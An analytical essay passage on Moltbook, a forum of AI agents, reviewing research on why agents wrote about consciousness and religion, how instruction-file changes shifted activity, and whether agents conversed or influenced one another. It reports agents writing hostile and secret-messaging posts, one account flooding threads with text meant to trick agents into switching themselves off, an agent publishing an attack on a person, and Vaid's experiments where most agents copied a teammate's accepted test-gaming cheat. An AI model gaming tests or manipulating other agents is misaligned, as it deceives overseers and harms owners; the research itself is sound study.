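Moltbook suggested some of these subjects to agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* lists three ideas that skill.md gave for posts. An agent could describe help it had given its owner that day, ask the others how to solve a hard problem, or "start a discussion about AI/agent life". A copy of an early version on ClawHub, a site where people share OpenClaw skills, has different wording. Its list of ideas includes "Start discussions about AI topics", and one of its sample searches is "What do agents think about consciousness?" That search is only there to show how the search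 function works, but it also gives a new agent an idea of what the others discuss.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li searched 226,938 posts for text matching the three suggestions and found 5,585, or 2.46 percent. Of these, 3,110 were about AI life, 1,720 asked for advice on a problem and 755 described helping an owner. The matching posts averaged 38.16 upvotes, compared with 7.74 for other posts, and about 1.4 times as many comments.

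Taken at face value, 2.46 percent is too small to account for the themes. Before the shutdown, 10.2 percent of posts matched Li's keywords for consciousness, but only 1.37 percent of posts over the whole study matched the AI-life suggestion. However, Li's search probably misses many posts that the suggestions inspired, because an agent could easily take up a suggestion in its own words. Only 0.33 percent of posts matched the suggestion about helping an owner, yet the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, appeared in 17.2 percent of posts before the shutdown. The search may also count posts that the suggestions didn't inspire, since agents might have discussed AI life without any prompting.

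Posts that matched the suggestions made up 2.46 percent of the total but received about 11 percent of all upvotes, calculated by multiplying Li's averages by the number of posts. Anyone who sorted the forum by score would therefore have seen them disproportionately often. They averaged 4.9 times as many upvotes as other posts, but this doesn't show that agents particularly liked these subjects, because Li classed 52.5 percent of the other posts as promotional, against 16.6 percent of the matching ones.

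### What OpenClaw's files tell an agent about itself

An agent on default settings had already read about its own existence before it joined Moltbook. The default SOUL.md, as printed in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, includes the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh" and "These files are your memory", and calls the file "your soul". The default AGENTS.md describes a setup file as "your birth certificate" and instructs the agent to "figure out who you are". These are the April versions, and the January wording may have differed slightly.

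The Church of Molt's tenet that memory is sacred is close to a religious paraphrase of these files. The agents' popular complaints about forgetting also describe a real feature of the program, since the agents do lose their memory.

Two of the Columbia researchers' agents had a philosophical exchange although their instructions didn't suggest a topic. One used Claude Sonnet and the other a GPT model. Both had the default SOUL.md, and their checklist only told them to find interesting posts and comment. In a thread about memory, the Claude agent argued that using a memory changes it, and asked "what is the thing that persists?" The GPT agent replied that what lasts is probably the route by which a memory comes back into use. The researchers picked this exchange as an example, so it doesn't show how common such discussions were. The agents may also have just followed the subject of the post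 above them.

A direct test would be to delete the lines about waking up fresh for half the agents in a group, then compare how often each half writes about memory. The Columbia study had a suitable setup, but it measured length, style and choice of submolt, not subject.

### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

To find out how much the instruction files steered agents, Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 archived copies from the Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages. The copies, 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and 2 of rules.md, dated from 30 January to 5 March. The researchers found six changes between successive copies. For each change, they compared activity in the seven days before with the seven days after, or with four days after for the last change.

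| Date | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on agents' first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.91 to 3.96 (down 88%) |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Such posts per day there: 24,055 to 4,167 (down 83%) |
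| 25 February | Arithmetic puzzle; looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 (up 160%) |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 (down 48%) |

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat these as natural experiments and conclude that hard limits work. But every agent fetched the same files, so no control group kept following the old ones. Moltbook was also changing quickly for other reasons, and several of the effects look weaker when compared with other figures from the same study.

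The cryptocurrency rule is the clearest case. Cryptocurrency made up 40.5 percent of the posts in m/general before the rule and 35.7 percent afterwards. These shares imply that other posts in m/general fell from about 35,000 a day to 7,500, or 79 percent, which a rule against cryptocurrency promotion can't explain. The week before the rule included the surge of 11 and 12 February, so posts of every kind would probably have dropped anyway, and the rule may have had very little effect.

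The limits on new agents coincided with the arrival of token-minting scripts, which post but rarely comment. The limit of three posts on the first day also doesn't seem to have been strictly enforced, since new agents still averaged 3.57 first-day posts after it was introduced, compared with 3.78 before.

Moltbook introduced the verification puzzle and relaxed its advice on following other agents on the same day, 25 February, so the data can't separate their effects. Daily posts rose 160 percent, but verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, as their share of all posts fell from 60.3 to 27.6 percent. Most of the additional posts were still waiting for an answer to the puzzle. Many probably came from scripts, since cryptocurrency's share of m/general rose from 15.1 to 53.1 percent.

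The study attributes the drop in March to one new line in the checklist, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." That line could plausibly make agents post less. But the redesign also replaced eight steps with four and changed their order, and cryptocurrency posts seem to have fallen by more than half. A minting script doesn't need the checklist to post, so something else must have reduced at least some of the posting.

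### Checklist steps and general advice

Zerhoudi and colleagues also conclude that agents carried out steps in the checklist but ignored general advice, such as skill.md's recommendation to upvote helpful posts. This is plausible given how OpenClaw works. An agent may read skill.md only when it joins, and a summary may have replaced the file in its context by the next day, but the agent loads the checklist again on each visit. *Behavioral Determinants* reports that by April, the standard heartbeat message also included instructions to follow HEARTBEAT.md "strictly" and not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". A model that follows this message will fetch the checklist and work through it. General advice to upvote good posts doesn't specify when in a visit to do so.

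The before-and-after figures support the distinction between steps and advice less well than the study suggests. Upvoting became a checklist step in March, but the share of posts receiving upvotes went from 62.5 percent in the week before to 60.9 percent afterwards. The share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. The new checklist also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. Four days may be too short to see the effect, as the researchers acknowledge about the replies. For now, the distinction rests more on how the program works than on the forum's statistics.

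None of the six changes included an instruction to write about consciousness, religion or revolt, or to stop writing about them. Other features persisted through all six, including the agents' flattering tone, similar vocabulary and near-identical descriptions of themselves. The study attributes these features to the models, but that doesn't quite follow, because much of the text in the instruction files also stayed the same. The study itself traces the crowding of m/general to example commands that never changed.

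Moltbook could easily have collected better evidence. It could have removed the suggestion about AI life from heartbeat.md for a random half of the agents, then compared how many posts about consciousness each half wrote.

### Forums and science fiction in the training data

Willison told the New York Times that one bot would wonder whether it was conscious, others would reply, and they would "play out science fiction scenarios" from their training data. On Moltbook, a model was given a context describing a forum where AI agents talked among themselves while people watched, and it had to continue that context. Most writing about such a situation is fiction in which the machines tend to question their own existence or turn on their makers.

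Training would explain the form of the posts too. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that Reddit is one of the main sources of training text, so models ought to be especially good at imitating its users. Bots had already done this on the subreddit r/subredditsimulator, but on Moltbook the agents played themselves and drew on their own recent work.

Some agents mistakenly wrote as if they were human. One post about a science fiction novel began "Rereading Accelerando as an AI is different", and Astral Codex Ten, which quotes it, asks what the agent was the last time it read the book. Another agent worried about what would happen when AI took over "our" productive labor. Both read like sentences from a human forum user, adapted to a forum for AIs.

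Imitation has limits, though. Within days, people and their agents had also built parodies of other sites, including AgentChan, modelled on the message board 4chan. Alexander found that agents there used 4chan's characteristic formatting correctly but weren't especially offensive. This is presumably because AI companies also train their models to be polite and helpful.

The same training may explain why revolt was so rare. Rebellious machines are common in science fiction, but before the shutdown only 0.43 percent of Moltbook posts matched Li's keywords for hostility to humans, against 10.2 percent for consciousness. If agents had only been repeating what they had read, they might have written much more about rebellion. The training text also includes nearly everything, from travel advice to recipes, so it can explain the agents' choice of topics only in combination with a context that favours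 some of them.

Religion has a more specific precedent in Spiralism, the name for vague faiths that some chatbots developed in long conversations with people before Moltbook. These faiths were about a light of consciousness awakening in the machine. Astral Codex Ten credits the writer Adele Lopez with the standard account of them. In the versions that involve people, the human partner becomes a "Flamebearer" who helps the AI awaken. Emergence, the Church of Molt's rival, was much the same faith without the human partner. The Church of Molt continued this tendency to found religions and added new lobster imagery.

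### What models discuss when left to themselves

Researchers had put language models in conversation with one another well before Moltbook. In the best-known experiment, from 2023, a Stanford team ran 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville. According to *Behavioral Determinants*, the agents spread rumours and formed relationships, which the Stanford team attributed mainly to the agents' memory and reflection. The agents had human characters and daily lives, and they are known for planning parties rather than doubting their own existence. Contact between models evidently isn't enough on its own to make them discuss consciousness. Hobbyists then tried looser arrangements, including Act I in 2024, in which several models and people shared chat channels.

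In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card describing its tests of Claude Opus 4. Part of it covered conversations between two copies of Claude. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher said he had let many pairs talk freely and then sorted the transcripts by topic and mood. Nearly all the conversations turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, then to "spirals of gratitude", and finally to what the company called a state of spiritual bliss. The system card, as quoted by the magazine Nautilus, describes this pattern as unexpected and says it "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors".

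Agents with assigned jobs also talked about spiritual topics. Anthropic had one agent, Claudius, running a vending machine and another, Cash, keeping it on task. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night chatting about "eternal transcendence", according to Astral Codex Ten.

One explanation is that a slight preference grows as two models respond to each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to asking an AI to copy an image, then copy the copy, and so on. The small biases add up until the picture is a caricature. If Claude leans even a little towards philosophy, each reply pushes the other instance further in that direction.

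Later tests suggest that the effect occurs in models from several companies but differs a lot between models, even among Anthropic's own. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, paired each of seven models with a copy of itself for conversations of 60 messages. Every conversation began with "Hello!" and had no assigned task. A separate model judged which of six phases each conversation had reached. The fifth was spiritual language, and the sixth was made up largely of symbols. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached those two phases before the conversation was half over. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

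It has also changed between generations of Claude. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |
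| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | About 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | About 50% |

Many of Moltbook's first agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which came between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 and isn't in the table. Still, the later topics resemble the forum's most famous post, in which Dominus said it couldn't tell whether it was experiencing something or simulating the experience, a question about both performance and uncertainty.

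Agents on Moltbook mostly raised consciousness in opening posts, so drift during conversation can't be the whole explanation. Li found 14,783 posts and comments matching the consciousness keywords, and 88.3 percent of them were posts. The matches made up about 5.8 percent of the posts in the data and 0.4 percent of the comments. Comments are shorter and Li collected only some of them, but if conversation had led agents to the subject, it would probably have come up more in the replies. The agents seem to have brought the subject to Moltbook or picked it up from the feed before writing.

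A model can produce claims about being conscious without another model to talk to. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes experiments in which a single model was told to keep attending to its own processing. GPT, Claude and Gemini models then regularly produced claims of having experiences, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models. An agent that reads about its soul and its missing memories, and then reads a page of other agents' posts on the same subject, is in a similar position. This seems to me the best explanation for the consciousness posts, although nobody has tested it on OpenClaw agents.

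### Role-play and intent

Owners' instructions make it harder to tell what the hostile and secretive posts meant. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that he searched X for the prompts people had given their agents and found only four examples. Most were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy", and one was "Post something provocative". An agent with that instruction might well write about revolt, and its owner could truthfully say that nobody had told it to. 10a Labs also points out that harmful posts needn't reflect the agent's own intent, because an owner can write the behaviour into its configuration files.

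One argument for treating the hostile posts as harmless role-play is that a model writes what a rebellious AI would say in that setting, just as it would write a pirate's lines for an owner who wanted a pirate. One agent on Moltbook did talk like a pirate. A model can write such a post without any plan to act on it later. The agents' conduct fits this reading. Alexander found that they were much better at starting things than at continuing them, and three days after the launch the forum was full of abandoned projects. The planned strike had three supporters and no clear demands. The best-known call for secret messaging came from an agent whose owner had made a messaging app, so the post looks more like an attempt to help the owner than a conspiracy against him.

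Lopez-Sola and colleagues found some further reassurance when they gave models 300 hazardous science requests after the models had talked to themselves. Most of the models with room to improve gave safe responses more often than before. The spiritual themes of the conversations may not have been the reason, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer. Because the test involved answering questions rather than using tools, and the conversations weren't about revolt, the results are weak evidence of what an agent would do after writing a manifesto.

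The reply to the role-play argument is that whether an agent is pretending matters less once it can act. Alexander imagines a man playing a barbarian warlord at a fair who stays in character so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. The town suffers the same harm whether or not he was really a barbarian. Similarly, an agent that pretends to write a program and produces one that runs has written a program, and if an agent deletes its owner's files while playing a rebel, the owner still loses the files.

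Some role-play on Moltbook had effects beyond the text. Agents that joined the Church of Molt ran a command that replaced their personality files. An account named after Sam Altman filled hundreds of threads with text meant to trick other agents into switching themselves off. Its owner claimed that the agent had started doing this by itself after being told to save the environment, but Alexander didn't believe the claim. *Behavioral Determinants* also cites a case outside the forum, Shambaugh's account of an AI agent that published an article attacking him. In each case, the consequences would be the same whether the agent meant what it did, was playing a part or was following orders.

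Intent still matters for predicting what an agent will do next, and Alexander proposes two tests for it that don't depend on whether the agent is conscious. The first is whether a post has real causes. An agent that complains about a cryptocurrency project would pass if it was working on one and complained more when the project went badly. The second is whether the post has real effects. The same agent would pass if it later chose to work on an online shop over a cryptocurrency site, and a religion that forbade using tools on the Sabbath would pass if its members' ordinary work stopped one day a week.

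Moltbook's public data can't answer these questions, because they are about what agents did elsewhere. Even the strike wouldn't have shown up there, since an agent could have switched models for a day and kept posting as usual. The evidence would have to come from owners' logs or the companies that sell access to the models.

In a controlled test, researchers could put agents that had written hostile posts, and others that hadn't, in a sealed copy of an owner's computer and give them an easy opportunity to do harm. If the hostile group acted no differently, the posts were probably only talk. If it caused more harm, the researchers could clear the session and restore the default SOUL.md. The harm would have come from the role if it then stopped, while continued harm would suggest a cause in the model itself. Owners would need to worry even if the role were the cause, because agents keep their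 sessions and files by default.

The result might also change as models improve. Alexander attributed the failed projects partly to the limits of Claude Opus 4.5, which could then complete about half of the programming tasks that take a person four hours. More capable agents might be able to carry out a plot but stop short because they were trained not to cause harm. Or that training, which works well in ordinary chats, might fail in a setting as unusual as a forum of AI agents.

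## Did the agents hold conversations and influence one another?

Agents on Moltbook commented on one another's posts millions of times, but few of the comments led to a conversation. Most discussions stopped at direct replies to the post, and the post's author usually didn't join in. Researchers who looked for lasting changes in what agents wrote after contact with others found almost none. Yet in experiments from November 2026, almost all the agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating did the same.

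Two agents are having a conversation if each replies to the other and the replies are relevant to what came before. On a forum, this should show up as returned comments, replies to replies, and comments on the post's subject. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, uses similar criteria and warns that many accounts reacting separately to one popular post can superficially resemble a conversation.

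One agent influences another if the second behaves differently than it would have without the contact, so testing for influence requires a comparison with agents that had no such contact. An agent can be influenced by reading a post, even without a conversation.

### Short threads and absent authors

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 519,297 threads from Moltbook's first 40 days that had at least one comment. In 85.6 percent of them, nobody replied to a comment, so the thread never passed depth 1. Only 0.5 percent reached depth 3, although the deepest reached 47. In 91.4 percent of the threads, the post's author never commented. On Reddit, according to the same study, authors take part in roughly 30 to 40 percent of their own threads.

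The researchers classed 39.5 percent of threads as hijacked, meaning that a single account other than the author wrote more than half of the comments. This figure also sounds worse than it is, because a thread with just one comment from another agent meets the definition, and the typical thread had only two commenters. A more informative finding is that an account other than the author left five or more comments in one thread in 58,747 cases, compared with 4,954 cases for authors.

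The early snapshots all show little back-and-forth in the comments. Holtz found that 93.5 percent of comments from the first three and a half days never received a reply. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that 88.8 percent of comments over nine days replied directly to a post, and *The Moltbook Illusion* puts that share at 93.8 percent over two weeks. Holtz reports a maximum comment depth of 5. Zhang and colleagues report 4, which is equivalent because they count a direct reply to a post as depth 0 rather than 1.

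De Marzo and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but they cover only discussions with 25 to 99 comments. The typical discussion in that range reached depth 3, and only 13.2 percent were flat. Most threads were much smaller, and a thread with one comment is flat by definition. Busy discussions evidently had some replies to replies, while most other threads had none.

Even the busy discussions hardly deepened as they grew. De Marzo and colleagues found that depth rose in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.1, while width, the largest number of comments at any one depth, rose in proportion to that number raised to the power 1.1. A discussion with ten times as many comments would therefore be about 1.3 times as deep and 12.6 times as wide.

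### Quick comments and the subject of the post

In the Passau data, the median first comment came after 55 seconds, and a tenth of first comments came within 6 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that this is too fast for reading a post and composing a reply, but acknowledge that a language model could do both within seconds. A new post can also get a fast comment even if no agent is watching the feed continuously. If 5,000 agents each check the feed every half hour at different times, one of them looks at it every 0.36 seconds on average.

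It is harder to tell whether the comments were about the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured word overlap, the percentage of the different words in two texts that appear in both. They report an overlap between comments and posts of 0.69 percent in one part of their paper and 3.2 percent in another, and conclude that the comments were generic.

A relevant comment can easily score this low, though. If a post has 100 different words and a comment has 20, four of which also appear in the post, the overlap is 4/116, or 3.4 percent. Holtz found an average overlap of 4.1 percent between pairs of different messages sampled from the whole forum. The Passau figure would be informative only if compared with the overlap between the same comments and unrelated posts.

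The Passau team also used a program trained on debates and social media conversations to classify how comments related to posts. It classified 64.6 percent of comments as having no argumentative connection to the post, and only 0.01 percent as disagreeing with it. This is good evidence that agents rarely argued, but weaker evidence that they ignored the posts, because a comment that thanks the author or describes a similar experience can be on topic without supporting or disputing anything.

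There is some evidence that comments responded to what the post said. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label hostile posts and comments from the forum's first month. About 3.6 percent of comments under ordinary posts were hostile, compared with 13.7 percent under hostile ones. If the comments had been generic, the two figures should have been about the same.

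### How often agents returned a comment

Reciprocity is the share of directed links that are returned. Suppose agent A comments on posts by B and C, and only B ever comments on a post by A. That makes three links, two of which form a returned pair, so reciprocity is two-thirds. In general,

reciprocity = 2 × returned pairs / directed links.

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 18,855 returned pairs among 1,151,825 directed links. The result is 2 × 18,855 / 1,151,825, or 3.3 percent.

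| Study | Period (2026) | What makes a link | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | Reply to a post or comment | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | Reply to a post or comment | 4.1% |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 28 January–8 February | Comment on a post only | 1.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | Comment by one agent to another | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | Interaction between two agents | 3.3% |

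The lowest figure is a minimum because *Let There Be Claws* counts only comments made directly on posts, and at most 100 per post. It omits replies to other comments, which are the usual way to hold a conversation on a forum.

Holtz's much higher figure comes from the same formula. The network had 70,145 directed links between 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs had links in both directions, and 2 × 6,899 / 70,145 gives 19.7 percent. But the network contained only 5,981 agents, who were probably more likely to encounter one another again in those first days.

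Accounts that commented everywhere arrived soon afterwards, and they lower reciprocity because hardly any of the agents they comment on will respond. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists the busiest commenters up to 8 February. Two of them, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, together wrote 330,896 comments, or 18 percent of the total, and received 5,900. Excluding such accounts from the network would give a better idea of how ordinary agents behaved.

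The human baselines are of limited use for comparison. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3 percent with 22 percent on Twitter, but the Twitter figure counts accounts that follow each other. A follow takes one click and lasts until it is undone, while each comment has to be written, so two people can follow each other for years without exchanging a word. They also cite a range of 30 to 60 percent, once for Reddit and once for online communities in general, but don't state which links it covers.

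*The Moltbook Illusion* reports that reciprocity on Moltbook was 23 times lower than in human social networks. This comparison is also flawed unless the human figure counts comments too. Agents on Moltbook clearly returned few comments, but these baselines don't show how many comments people would have returned on a similar forum.

Zhang and colleagues add that the quarter of agents that wrote most about identity and consciousness interacted with 38 percent fewer accounts than the second-highest quarter. They call this a "performative identity paradox", but agents in the second-highest quarter had the most partners of any group, so the number of partners didn't simply fall as identity talk increased. Comparing the top quarter with that peak also makes the drop look as large as possible.

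### Moltbook beside Reddit

Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, made a fairer comparison by setting Moltbook's first six months, up to 31 July, against six months of Reddit from 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create their own boards. On both sites, they counted two accounts as linked if one had commented on something the other had published.

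The researchers then counted the patterns of who commented on whom within groups of three accounts. Groups in which one account commented on two others and neither responded were much more common on Moltbook than on Reddit. Reddit had more chains, in which A comments on B and B comments on C, and more groups in which accounts commented on each other.

This supports the view that Moltbook's interactions were unusually one-sided, although a few prolific accounts can dominate such a count. An account that addresses comments to ten strangers who don't respond creates 45 one-sided groups, and one that does this with 1,000 strangers creates almost 500,000. Moltbook's commenters averaged 390 comments each, compared with 62 on Reddit. The difference between the sites may therefore partly reflect how much accounts commented, rather than how a typical agent treated the accounts it met.

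Di Ciocco and colleagues also compared the subjects of boards that shared many users. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same subject, these boards averaged 0.609 on Reddit and 0.426 on Moltbook, while random groupings scored about 0.35 on both. People on Reddit seem to have moved between related boards much more than agents did on Moltbook. The content of Moltbook's boards drifted further from their names over the six months, while Reddit's stayed fairly stable.

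De Marzo and colleagues emphasize the similarities with human forums. As on Reddit, a few posts attracted a huge number of comments while most attracted hardly any. The rate at which a discussion grew, relative to its size, fell roughly in inverse proportion to its age. Under exact inverse proportion, a ten-hour-old discussion would grow at a tenth of the relative rate of a one-hour-old one, but the researchers' fitted exponent of −1.23 puts it at about a seventeenth. Earlier research had found a similar decline on Twitter.

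On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many, because upvotes grew with the number of comments to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the poster's standing, contentious subjects or an early end to voting could explain the difference, and ruled out all four.

The lack of an upvoting step in Moltbook's early checklist doesn't explain it either. If that only made agents less likely to upvote, every post would lose the same share of its upvotes and the exponent would stay at 1. One possibility is that larger discussions contained more repeated comments by the same accounts, which could comment many times but normally upvote only once.

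Neither the unequal attention nor its decline shows that agents were conversing. Holtz makes a similar point about the short chains of contacts that connected most Moltbook agents, which also occur in networks without social interaction. Attention may fade simply because agents that request the newest posts don't see older ones. De Marzo and colleagues' results are compatible with the flat threads and missing replies, because even without talking to one another, agents can distribute their attention much as people do.

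### Did contact change what agents wrote?

Li, Li and Zhou ran the most direct tests of whether agents adapted to one another, using 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They converted each post's meaning into numbers so that they could compare posts and average an agent's posts to find its usual subject matter.

For each agent with at least ten posts, they compared the earlier half of its posts with the later half. Most agents changed modestly. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the forum's average as towards it. The agents that posted most changed least, partly because an average of 100 posts varies less than an average of ten.

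The next test asked whether agents wrote more of what the forum liked. The researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten. They took the three posts with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and measured how far the agent's average moved relative to each group in the next block:

net progress = change in distance from low-scoring posts − change in distance from high-scoring posts.

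Net progress adds how far an agent's next posts moved away from its failures to how far they moved towards its successes. If the posts are 0.03 further from its failures and 0.02 closer to its successes, net progress is 0.05. A positive number means the agent moved towards what had worked. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so votes seem to have had little effect on what agents wrote next.

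Li, Li and Zhou tested whether contact influenced agents by comparing each agent's posts from before and after it commented on another agent's post, typically 20 before and 20 after. Influence should have made the later posts closer in meaning to the post the agent commented on. On average they were no closer, and the result was nearly the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day.

This is good evidence against large, lasting influence, but the test has limits. An agent needs 40 posts to fill two such windows, while authors in the data averaged between seven and eight. The agents that qualified were therefore unusually prolific, and some were probably scripts that read nothing. Brief influence would also be hard to detect, because if a comment affected only the agent's next post, the other 19 in the window would dilute the effect. The agent may also have read some of the comparison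 posts, since they came from the same forum on the same day.

The researchers also looked for lasting leaders. They ranked each day's agents by the attention they received, giving more weight to attention from prominent agents. Only a handful stood out on any day, and they kept changing. Finally, they published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, but only five of those had comments that named an account or post, and only one had valid recommendations. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the agents had no shared memory of who mattered. That may be right, but the lack of comments on the other 30 posts doesn't establish that agents had nothing to recommend.

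Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about votes. For 9,214 agents, they compared the posts written before and after the agent's most upvoted post with the agent's profile description. The later posts of 71 percent of the agents were less like the description, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers take this as a sign that upvotes pulled agents away from their stated personalities.

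Time alone could explain much of the decline. In the same study, agents drifted from their descriptions over their first week whether or not one of their posts had become popular. Many agents also started with an introduction, which naturally resembles a profile. Token-minting messages, which don't resemble anyone's profile, made up 57.2 percent of the collection and surged on 9 February. An agent that began minting would seem to have changed personality even if it had never looked at its votes. Li, Li and Zhou's result is more convincing because they compared it with shuffled scores.

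The same study has better evidence of short-term influence. On boards that weren't about cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts discussing the minting messages, 305 of them complaints. One agent wrote "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the messages' format. Complaints also appeared on boards that had received no minting messages. These agents, or their owners, had evidently noticed what others were posting and written about it. Such a reaction could easily fail to show up in an average over 20 posts.

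### The feed and the checklist

All these figures may reflect the routine the agents followed rather than what agents can do. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that 85.9 percent of first contacts between agents came through new posts in the feed, and few through mentions, direct messages or popular posts. Until about 1 March, Moltbook's checklist also had no step for answering replies. Even a model strongly inclined to converse would produce flat threads and unreturned comments if it read a page of new posts, commented on a few and then stopped until its next session.

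Moltbook can't show that language models are incapable of conversation. The agents in the Smallville simulation formed relationships. Two copies of Claude in a private channel keep talking because each message prompts the next and there is nobody else to answer.

The checklist is probably only part of the explanation. The share of threads in which the author took part didn't rise in the four days after Moltbook made answering replies the top priority. The data from Di Ciocco and colleagues run five months past that change and still show mostly one-way interaction, but they also include the busy launch weeks, so they don't show the later period separately.

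De Marzo and colleagues found that the depths of discussions clustered around one value at launch, but around two over the full eight months. Some later discussions may have worked differently from the early ones, and monthly figures would show whether agents had begun to answer one another more.

### Cheating that spread between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested influence under controlled conditions. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

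In the team experiments, each agent could open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted. Depending on the experiment, the file labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before running it, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which gave these results:

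| What the agent saw before submitting | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of an accepted cheat is far too large for that to matter. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models. With one accepted cheat in the file instead of none, cheating rose from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra.

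Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat the label as permission. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, cheated after reading a sentence that explained how submissions were accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. But a cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Both effects probably contributed.

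Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11 percent in the first round after it began cheating to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When honest agents planted in the network posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

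Warnings worked less well once a cheat had been accepted. In a smaller experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 percent after the same warning about an accepted one.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

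### Why both results can hold

Vaid measured what agents did immediately after reading a teammate's code, while Li, Li and Zhou looked for a change across many later posts. A language model generates text from whatever is in its context, so a post can strongly affect an agent's next action and have no effect a day later. The influence doesn't have to come from another agent. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, and all 84 copied it when it came from a teammate.

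Vaid's follow-up tests support this explanation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem and an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 versus 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

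On default settings, an exchange stays in an OpenClaw agent's session for a while but not indefinitely, so the agent is somewhere between continuing a conversation and starting again from notes.

Vaid's agents also all worked on the same problem, so they could use a teammate's cheat at once. An agent that read a post about memory on Moltbook had no test to pass and no particular reason to write about memory next. A visible "accepted" is also a clearer signal than a few upvotes. Vaid's agents saw the same few teammates in every round, while Moltbook's feed mostly showed an agent new posts by different accounts.

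Moltbook posts may have spread more easily when they contained something agents could use directly, such as the minting commands, which claimed tokens for whoever sent them. Li, Li and Zhou interpret the spread of these commands as rapid coordination driven by incentives. But people may equally have been copying scripts from one another, and the public data can't distinguish between these explanations.

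An agent can also prolong an influence by saving the text behind it to a file. Agents that joined the Church of Molt replaced their personality files, so they would have kept reading its text even without further contact with other members. The tests of adaptation covered only agents' posts, so an agent that had changed its files but kept posting about its usual subjects would have counted as unchanged.

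## What security and privacy harms came of it?

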